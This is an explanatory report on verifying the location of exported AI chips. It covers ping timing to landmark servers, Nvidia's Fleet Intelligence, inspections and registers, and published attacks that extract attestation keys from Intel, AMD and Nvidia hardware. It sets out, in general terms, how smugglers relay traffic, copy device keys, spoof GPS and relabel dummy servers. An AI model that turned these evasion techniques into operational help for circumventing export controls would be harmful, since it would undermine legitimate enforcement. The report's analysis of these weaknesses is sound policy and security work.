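Johor is the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore. If a chip there answers a landmark server in Singapore after 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away if the signal travels through fibre, or 450 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre, and at least 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

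The island province of Hainan is closer to Singapore than Shenzhen is, starting just under 2,000 km away. To rule out Hainan and everything north of it, even if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the landmark should accept only replies that arrive within about 13 milliseconds. A chip in Johor could lose 10 milliseconds to signing, congestion and detours and still pass. Much of the known and suspected diversion has run through Malaysia and Singapore, so these favorable distances apply to an important part of the problem.

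IAPS used real ping data to work through a closer case, in which a chip is in Tokyo and its nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.3 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka by fibre, so IAPS concludes that it is not in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48.5 milliseconds. That would only place the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka, even though Shanghai is less than 1,400 km away. The slow reply would at least give investigators a reason to look.

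The Tokyo result assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 9.3-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because a chip that was really there would reply in a fraction of the time.

Location is harder still to prove in northern Vietnam, and C4ADS found that smugglers have sent chips through the country. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border with the Chinese region of Guangxi, so a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds by the fibre standard, or 0.9 by the strict one, to prove that it is on the Vietnamese side. A verifier might settle for ruling out Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, which is a likelier place for a data centre than the hills along the border. Nanning is about 330 km from Hanoi, so the chip would have 3.3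 milliseconds, or 2.2 by the strict standard. A 2-millisecond uncertainty in the signing time, which was harmless in Johor, would use up most of either limit.

Indirect routing can make the check impossible to pass. According to the design memo, internet providers in less developed networks sometimes send domestic traffic through another country. If the chip's provider and the landmark's provider exchanged their traffic in Hong Kong, a message between two buildings in Hanoi would travel about 1,740 km each way. The reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, and the resulting circle would cover much of southern China, so an honest customer would fail every time.

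Allowing chips in Hanoi 20 milliseconds to reply would make the check nearly useless. A smuggler could put the chips in Nanning and lease a private line to Hanoi, where the reply would arrive after 3.3 milliseconds plus signing time. At IAPS's rates, the line would cost roughly $20,000 to $300,000 a month, assuming a provider would lease one across that border. It would be better to put a landmark on the same provider's network as the chip, or even in the same data centre, so that replies from chips that really are in Hanoi no longer take the detour.

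### Landmarks, accuracy and cost

IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips are not in restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, a landmark might cover only one large city and its surroundings. The design memo recommends renting servers in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

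Landmarks inside China would make the map more precise, but Chinese agents could tamper with them. Someone who controls a landmark can make it report any signal delay, including one shorter than physics allows. IAPS cites Jiang and colleagues (2021), who showed that an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks can shift a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. The design memo favors a method by Sheng and colleagues (2024) that stays accurate when a minority of landmarks are unreliable.

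The published accuracy figures are encouraging but come from favourable places. According to the design memo, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. IAPS also cites a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense and well placed. CSET more cautiously puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

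Supporters of a tracking mandate tend to quote a mid-range figure for the error. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a median of about 60 miles and infers "near perfect country-level accuracy". That inference holds for Johor but not for Hanoi, where 60 miles is most of the distance to the border. Half of the errors are also larger than the median. Europe and the United States have some of the best-connected networks in the world, so the same number of landmarks may well give less accurate results in Southeast Asia. The design memo calls for tests in the countries where the system would be used.

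Another problem with quoting these figures as evidence against smuggling is that a median error describes how accurate an estimate is when nobody is interfering with it. The physical limit is much harder to cheat, but it usually gives a far larger circle of possible locations. A verifier therefore can't claim both the precision of the median error and the security of the physical limit for the same measurement.

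Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a small team of data-centre security specialists has demonstrated ping-based location on an Nvidia H100, using ordinary servers rented through Google Cloud Run. This is good evidence that the method needs no new hardware, since the H100 has been on sale for years and already contains a signing key. It is much weaker evidence about how the method would perform on thousands of chips whose owners had a financial stake in the result.

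Cost is the smallest obstacle. IAPS originally estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with each landmark costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. A later IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, is much higher. It assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 320 of the chips in the invented shipment. Transformer adds that rented servers like those in the demonstration could make the system cheaper. None of these estimates includes the cost of investigating failed checks.

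### Why not use GPS?

GPS would be far more precise than timed replies, with errors as small as 3 metres in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals, and the ordinary civilian signals are not encrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to do this for about $200. In another experiment, a University of Texas at Austin team steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

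An AI chip would be an even easier target than a yacht, because its owner controls the building around it and can leave the transmitter next to the rack indefinitely. Satellite signals also don't easily pass through the walls and metal of a data centre, so an honest owner would probably have to install an antenna outside. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signals with a built-in proof of origin, and the design memo suggests using them as a second check at sites near a border. This makes signals harder to forge, but it may not stop someone from capturing genuine signals in one place and replaying them in another. IAPS thinks even encrypted systems could have this weakness.

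Locating a chip by its internet address is even cheaper to defeat, because an owner in Shenzhen can send all traffic through a rented computer in Singapore. IAPS puts the cost of one demonstrated attack on network-based location at under $120.

The same trick fails if the verifier times the reply and requires the chip's signature. The rented computer in Singapore could answer the landmark quickly, but it doesn't have the chip's key. If it forwards the challenge to Shenzhen for a signature, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The verifier needs the signature to confirm that the chip itself replied, and the time to limit how far away the chip could be.

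### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company first presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping chips healthy and made it generally available in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

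The customer installs a small open-source program, which Nvidia calls an agent, on every server. The agent reads data such as each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and memory errors, and by default sends it to Nvidia's cloud service once a minute. It can only read this data and can't slow down or disable a chip.

A separate function checks the chip's identity and firmware. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate on the chip. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *Configuration* page says the check runs every 24 hours by default. The customer can change that setting or turn the check off, in which case the chip stops attesting.

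Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, its agent runs without attestation. The demonstration on an H100 suggests that this is a limit of Nvidia's product rather than of the chip. Because the agent's code is public and runs on the owner's computer, a dishonest owner could write a version that reports made-up chips and temperatures. Without attestation, Nvidia would have no signature to check those reports against.

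It is less clear how the software establishes location. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that customers assign machines to these zones themselves. Nvidia's *Usage* page describes the zone as an optional label that the customer enters when registering a machine and can later change or erase. A compute zone is therefore only the customer's claim about where a machine is, and is no better as evidence than an address on a customs form.

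Journalists have described something closer to ping-based verification. TRT World reports that in December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* adds that the check would be optional and would compare response times with a table of expected values. Reports from late 2026, including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, also mention delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays an article from *The Register* in Vietnamese, the chip's certificate signs the whole data package, including the network delay.

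Nvidia's technical pages don't support this. Its May 2026 post mentions signatures only for the firmware and configuration measurements. The list of what the agent can monitor doesn't include delay to a landmark, and the data flow on Nvidia's *Architecture* page includes no timed challenge. Nvidia could still do the timing on its own servers. The agent stores an address for a "nonce" (a random number used once), so Nvidia may already have most of what it needs for a timed exchange.

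Even then, the result would depend on how much of the delay Nvidia could explain. The agent has to request the evidence from the chip and send it, and customers may route the traffic through an intermediate computer. If those steps took 100 to 200 milliseconds and Nvidia couldn't tell how long they had taken in a given case, the chip's distance would be uncertain by 10,000 km of fibre. A useful check would need a short exchange designed for timing, like the one in the design memo.

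Nvidia has not published an accuracy figure in kilometres. The Decoder describes the accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services, which varies widely. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the November announcement didn't explain how the location check would work in an audit, and Voltgrid News adds that it didn't list the chip models covered. An error of several hundred kilometres would hardly matter for a data centre in Johor, but it could make the check useless for one in Hanoi, which is much closer to China.

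## What do location checks miss, and can inspections fill the gap?

Ping-based verification works by timing a chip's replies to a landmark server, so it can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. Chips in crates or warehouses have no power, and chips in isolated data centres have no connection to the server. The method misses both, even if their device keys are secure. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, identifies shipping and warehousing as the stages where the method reveals little. The Hao Global and Super Micro cases suggest that smugglers do much of their work at those stages.

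### When a chip stops replying

A smuggled chip usually wouldn't reply to a location check, so the check wouldn't reveal that it was in, say, Shenzhen. The new owner controls the network and can block the landmark server's messages, or not install the software that makes contact. The verifier would then know only that the chip had stopped replying or had never started.

Legally held chips can also stop responding to location checks. They burn out, lose their connection during a move or sit in storage as spares, and some operators keep whole data centres off the internet for security. The proposed remedy is to require a report when a chip fails to respond for a prolonged period. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 does this in effect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its reporting clause, which requires a report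 to BIS on any chip whose security mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that the chip has not been illegally diverted.

Such a rule blocks the easiest way to evade the check, which is to unplug the chip. How much it helps investigators depends on the grace period. In the invented shipment, the broker sent 512 chips to Shenzhen after a month. BIS would hear about them at the end of the second month if the grace period were 30 days, but not until the end of the fourth if it were 90, when the shell company may no longer exist. The clock also has to start when the chips leave the exporter. If it started with a chip's first reply, a broker could avoid it by never switching the chips on.

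Investigators could learn more by looking at groups of chips, because faults are scattered, whereas diverted chips disappear by the server or the rack. If 512 chips at one address stop replying in the same week, the cause could be a power cut, a network change or a move, but in those cases the chips should soon start replying again. A broker could hide the diversion by removing one server a month and reporting each as a hardware failure, but 512 chips fill 64 servers, so this would take more than five years.

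The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill lets data centres with no outside connection undergo periodic on-site audits instead of answering pings. Without such an option, the rule would shut out customers who have good reasons to keep their data centres offline. But the option also lets a smuggler declare a site offline and replace a frequent automatic check with an occasional visit. BIS would have to inspect offline sites more often than others, or smugglers would have a strong incentive to claim that their sites were offline.

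US agents can also follow chips that have no power by hiding trackers in the shipment. Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays Reuters' findings that agents usually put the trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers. Some trackers were as large as a smartphone, and some shipments contained several.

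A tracker covers the part of the journey that pings miss, and it can give prosecutors evidence of the route. But agents need a reason to suspect a shipment before they can hide a tracker in it. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* says they used trackers only on selected shipments already under investigation. Smugglers also know about trackers. Fudzilla mentions court filings in which one member of an alleged smuggling ring warned another about them. Smugglers who unpack every server can find a phone-sized tracker without much difficulty.

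### Chips that are already abroad

Location checks also miss chips that shipped before anyone planned to track them. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia's location feature would appear first on Blackwell chips, and that the company was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Fleet Intelligence now runs on Hopper chips, but without attestation.

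AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough for location verification, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate. The demonstration on an H100 supports this, at least for Hopper chips. But an update only works on chips whose owners install it, and nobody running smuggled H100s in Shenzhen has a reason to. The update would therefore miss the smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are already in China.

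Updates could still help with older chips that companies hold lawfully in places like Malaysia and might later resell. The clause Rehman quotes covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. As worded, it seems to require a security mechanism when a Malaysian owner sells an old H100 to a local buyer, but not while the owner keeps it. If the owner secretly sold the chip to China, it would leave without one. Nvidia could reduce this gap by making customers enrol their old chips before buying new ones. The gap will also matter less each year as newer chips replace older ones.

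### Where is the chip supposed to be?

A chip's location is useful to an investigator only if someone has a record of where the chip should be. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a company in Johor, and a location check now places it in Jakarta. The company may have broken the rules, or it may have sold the chip lawfully to an Indonesian firm. After two or three resales, the exporter may not know which.

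Sales figures are a poor substitute for that record. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that most advanced chips sold to Singapore on paper never enter the country. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip sales revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there.

The obvious remedy is a register of chips and their owners. In 2024, IAPS recommended combining location pings with a central register. CNAS (2025) proposed filling it by having companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which CNAS thinks BIS could require under its existing powers. The March 2026 bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and Rehman wants the record to be mandatory. Chris McGuire,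 a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the US government should at least be able to see any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world.

A register could help investigators in the Megaspeed affair. Bloomberg's and Nvidia's totals differed by about 50,000 chips, and a total can't show which chips are missing. With a register, investigators would have a list of ID numbers to look for. They could also look up the last registered owner of the 32 B300s that Lava found.

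A register on its own only records what buyers and sellers report. It would have listed Hao Global as the lawful owner of its chips, at an address in Texas. The register would become useful once pings from that address failed to arrive, so it adds most when combined with a location check.

Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The power figures are useful because the electricity company can confirm them. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a hall reported to be running 1,000 of these servers should use about 10 megawatts. A buyer could explain a low reading by claiming that the servers were still waiting for installation, but that becomes less plausible with each month, since buyers have little reason to store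 such expensive chips for a year.

Someone also has to keep the register up to date and act on it. If the duty to report passed to each new owner of a chip, it would often end up with a smuggler. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and checking it, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

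CSET would have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia currently has such a conflict, because it runs Fleet Intelligence and earns its money from the customers it would have to report. Central responsibility seems the most valuable of these remedies, since without it a missing report or an unexpected location has no clear meaning.

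Registers and pings cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. A company in Beijing may be renting a chip in Johor that replies on time from its registered rack. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power through rentals of this kind. The November 2026 rule addresses such rentals through the data centre's customer records, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a chip already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if its use changes.

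### How CSET compared the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examined whether any method works better than pings. It sorted the candidates into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

CSET then judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful, a dishonest owner can't fake it, and the verifier can repeat the check over the chip's life.

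Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method falls short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. An owner who mails a chip to an inspector proves that they have it, but the parcel could have started in Shenzhen and gone through a forwarding address in Malaysia. A video shows only what the owner chooses to film, and Avellar warns that AI can now generate the whole feed. Inventory software often relies on information the owner enters, as Fleet Intelligence does for its compute zones. An owner can also imitate GPS signals or send traffic through a rented computer elsewhere.

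Avellar still sees a use for video as a cheaper step between a failed ping and a visit. That seems reasonable if the auditor directs the walk through the building, because an instruction to turn left and open the third rack is harder to prepare for than a request for a recording. But video is a way to decide which sites to visit in person, and passing shouldn't be enough on its own to clear an owner.

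To choose between the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, modelling the cost of pings and physical inspections and the number of diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET's cost-benefit analysis still concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

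A rough calculation with invented figures shows why inspections do so badly. Suppose each inspection cost $25,000 and the annual budget was $12.5 million, the top of IAPS's later estimate for a ping system. That would pay for 500 visits a year. If the chips were spread over 5,000 sites, inspectors choosing at random would visit a tenth of the sites each year and find about a tenth of the diverted chips, assuming every visit detected any diversion. Pings would be better value if they exposed more than a tenth. Inspections would do better if most chips were in a few hundred large data centres, because 500 visits could cover all of those centres.

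The figure of ten million makes the result sound more certain than it is, because ten possible values for each of seven inputs already give ten million combinations, and all of them share the model's basic assumptions. The result would probably not hold if smugglers could easily make diverted chips answer from the right place, since a ping system that finds nothing isn't worth any cost. A failed ping is also weaker evidence of smuggling than an empty rack found during an inspection. Still, CSET's conclusion is probably right for the ordinary case, where a broker cannot fake a reply, because checking every chip automatically is such a large advantage.

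Despite this result, CSET has reservations about pings, citing their cost and shortcomings. It would let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

### What inspectors add

An inspector can settle what a failed ping leaves open. Someone who visits the site can see whether the chips have burned out, are still in their boxes or have gone. The inspector doesn't have to count everything, either. If a share *f* of the chips on the site's list is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is approximately

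1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 22 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs to look for about 230 to have the same chance. The inspector has to choose the chips on the spot, because the owner, if given the choice, will pick chips that are still there.

Choosing which sites to visit, and when, is harder. Suppose inspectors visit a random one in 20 sites each year. In the invented shipment, a visit in the first month would find all 512 chips in place, and the broker would then send them to Shenzhen with a clean inspection on record. DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly waited until the inspectors had left before dismantling the servers. A later visit would find an empty hall, but the chance of one within a year is only about 5%. If inspectors instead went where pings had failed,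 they would visit soon after the chips disappeared.

BIS can't afford many visits. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that even this would leave it short of resources. Exporters or independent auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors. Avellar would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something odd.

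Inspections abroad also depend on the host country's cooperation. Wong has said that Singapore can facilitate American checks, and HeadTopics reports that it did so in June 2025, when US officials visited Megaspeed. That visit evidently didn't establish where the company's chips were, because Singapore was still investigating more than a year later. Other governments may be less willing to help.

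Arms control negotiators have faced the same difficulty. In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The number of visits was a political judgement about how much doubt and how much risk of spying each side could accept. A government that hosts data centres could well haggle over inspections for similar reasons.

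### Advance notice and dummy servers

The March 2026 bill provides for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that this wording doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner with notice can move things before the inspectors arrive, and the indictment in the Super Micro case describes what people can do with a little time to prepare.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises the court papers. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the buyer showed the inspectors non-working dummies. If each real server held eight chips, the count covered nearly 17,000 chips. According to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in the region.

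A Commerce Department inspection followed in December. The indictment describes a recording from the day before in which Ting-Wei Sun (the "fixer") and others loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swapped them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the stickers came from real servers and went onto dummies. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm assistant. These details come from an indictment, but Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts in the case, which makes the general account more credible.

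Relabeling other machines with the missing servers' serial numbers defeats random sampling. An inspector could pick 230 serial numbers from the list, find a matching sticker for each and report that nothing was missing, even if all the real servers were in China. Surprise visits would help because relabeling thousands of machines takes time. Switching the servers on would also help, although a buyer can claim that they are in storage and have no power supply yet.

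A better inspection would check the chips' signatures instead of their stickers. The inspector could choose servers at random, have the staff power them up and connect a portable landmark to the local network. Each chip would have to sign a fresh random number, which an empty case can't do. A dummy that forwarded the number to the real chip in Shenzhen would answer too late. This inspection would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. It would fail if the smuggler had copied the real chip's device key onto a machine in the room.

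## Can the secret key in a chip be stolen?

In the invented shipment, the location check failed because an engineer had copied the device keys of all 512 chips onto a machine in the rented hall. One ordinary computer could sign for all of them, because its processor can make thousands of signatures a second. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that location checks will work only if owners cannot read the keys inside their chips.

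Unlike most keys, which protect a device's owner from outsiders, a key that enforces export controls has to be safe from the owner. Researchers have stolen comparable keys from Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases with less than $1,000 worth of equipment. Those attacks did not obtain the device key of an Nvidia GPU, but they show that physical access can be enough to steal a key.

### How Nvidia stores and certifies the key

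Nvidia publishes few details about how the H100 works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. The manufacturer burns the device key into fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that hold their value permanently. Each chip has a different key, and only a small security processor inside the GPU can read it.

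The H100 signs its attestations with a key derived from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so new firmware means a new attestation key. A thief who copied only the attestation key could no longer use it once the verifier required a firmware update, but one who had the fused secret could probably work out every later key as well.

A verifier also needs to know that a key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. Nvidia certifies this through a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a key is genuine. The chain runs from Nvidia's root certificate, through one for the chip model and one for the factory's provisioning step, to the individual chip's certificate. At each check, the verifier uses an Nvidia online service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Revoking one chip's certificate makes that chip fail the check, while revoking the model's certificate makes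 every chip of that model fail, including those of honest owners.

Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia doesn't guarantee the key's security against attacks in which someone opens the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Tee and Happel cite an Nvidia white paper to the same effect, and name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the keys.

Gu and colleagues say such an attack is difficult and has a high chance of ruining the chip. The risk of ruin matters more to a smuggler than to most thieves, because the smuggler needs the chip to work afterwards. In the invented shipment, each chip cost about $39,000. A method that destroyed one chip in ten would add more than $4,000 to the cost of each remaining chip, not including the cost of the laboratory.

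### Cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on confidential computing, which is supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and attests to the customer that the protection is on. In all three attacks, the researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the memory modules and their sockets.

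*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, largely to one weakness. Under the same encryption key, the same data written to the same memory location always produces the same scrambled value. Someone who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can exploit that repetition without breaking the encryption.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an Intel processor's attestation key using an interposer that cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took no more than 45 minutes. For another attack, Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that worked on Intel and AMD servers and cost less than 50 euros.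 KU Leuven says an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

Those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. They took a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign attestations for computers that had no protection. Their set-up cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at around $170,000, so published estimates of an attack's cost can go out of date quickly.

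TEE.fail did not take a GPU's key, though it also led to reports that Nvidia's attestation had been broken. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and the researchers had already broken that protection. They could then present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, but that GPU still had to sign it.

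A timed location check would be much harder to fool this way, because the reply would still have to travel from the real GPU. The result is more worrying for any scheme that relies on the server's main processor for an important task, such as measuring the delay.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, to gain control of a workstation GPU's memory. The attackers then recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. That key was in the GPU's ordinary memory for less than a millisecond. It wasn't the device key, which Gu and colleagues say only the security processor can read.

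| Attack | Product | What the researchers obtained | Access needed | Equipment cost | GPU device key taken? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 | The processor's attestation key | Physical | Under $1,000 | No | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Contents of protected memory | Physical, limited | Under €50 | No | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | On Intel, the key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, keys of a protected program | Physical | Under $1,000 | No | Chuang and colleagues |
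| GPUBreach | Nvidia workstation GPU | Another program's private key | Ability to run code on the GPU | Not given | No | *GPUBreach* |

The cheap interposers probably can't take a data-centre GPU's key in the same way. Intel's attestation depends on a protected program that handles its key in the server's ordinary memory, and anyone with access to the server can pull out a memory module. An H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for an interposer. This is a reason to expect that stealing the GPU's key would cost more, but it doesn't prove the key is safe, because much of the design is secret and outsiders can't check it.

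### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel said WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it had no plans to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it doesn't count physical attacks among the threats its product guards against.

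A repair would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the encryption on current chips with a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

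These replies are reasonable if the server's owner is a reputable cloud company. Intel advises customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that their processors are in a trusted data centre, or by accepting only processors from an approved list.

For export controls, that advice is circular. A location check relies on the key to show where the chip is, so the chip's location can't be the reason for trusting the key. The vendors also ask customers to trust the chip's owner, who is the one suspected of smuggling.

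### How long AMD's keys lasted

AMD's server processors are a useful precedent because such keys were extracted from them, then extracted again after AMD redesigned the protection. AMD's first processors with this kind of confidential computing went on sale in 2017. In 2019, Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an owner could install old, flawed firmware, extract the chip's key and forge attestations for any firmware version, as Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. AMD couldn't fix this with an update because the key never changed.

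AMD responded in 2021 with a new key design in its Milan processors. Each processor has a root secret that only its unchangeable startup code is supposed to read. The startup code puts this secret through a one-way calculation many times and gives the firmware only the result. Newer firmware gets a result from an earlier step, so someone who breaks old firmware can't calculate the newer keys.

Within the year, Buhren and colleagues (2021) found a way to attack the new design. They briefly disturbed the power supply at the right moment, which made the processor accept firmware AMD hadn't signed. This let them extract the secrets from three generations of AMD processors, including Milan, but they had to open the server and attach equipment.

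In 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the secret key from a Milan chip using only software. They combined a known flaw in how the startup code accepts firmware with a newly discovered one, the lack of write protection on the fuses that hold the root secret. The attack requires full control of the server and its firmware, which the server's owner already has.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the firmware part of this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the theft of the root secret, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the theft depends on that earlier flaw. But Shen and Qin point out that Milan's startup code doesn't prevent a return to old firmware. The chip's owner can therefore reinstall a vulnerable version, take the root secret and calculate the keys for every later version.

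AMD's original design held for about two years. The replacement held for less than a year against attackers with laboratory skills, and for about five years against attackers using only software. These are upper limits, because they count only published attacks. AMD's record alone doesn't show how long Nvidia's protection will last, but *SGX.fail* reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every deployment of this type of protection.

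### One stolen key, one stolen identity

Each chip has its own key, so a thief who steals one key can impersonate only one chip. Defenders of location checks can cite this limit, but Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains why it doesn't protect customers in confidential computing. A customer can't tell that an attestation came from a leaked Intel key, so Keysight calls the attack "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

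A stolen key is much less useful for defeating location checks than for defeating confidential computing. A customer of confidential computing usually checks only that a machine is genuine, so one stolen key can make any number of fakes pass. A location check is for a specific chip, so the key from chip 4712 can't be used to pass the check for chip 4711. To hide 512 missing chips, the broker needs all 512 of their keys.

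How much protection this gives depends on how long it takes to steal each key. If someone could extract a GPU's key in 45 minutes, the time reported for WireTap, one technician would need 384 hours, or about ten working weeks, for the hypothetical shipment. At $100 an hour, that is $75 a chip, so an attack that must be repeated on each chip can still be cheap if repeating it takes little skill. The 80,000 or so chips in the Super Micro case would take one person 30 years, but 60 people could finish in six months.

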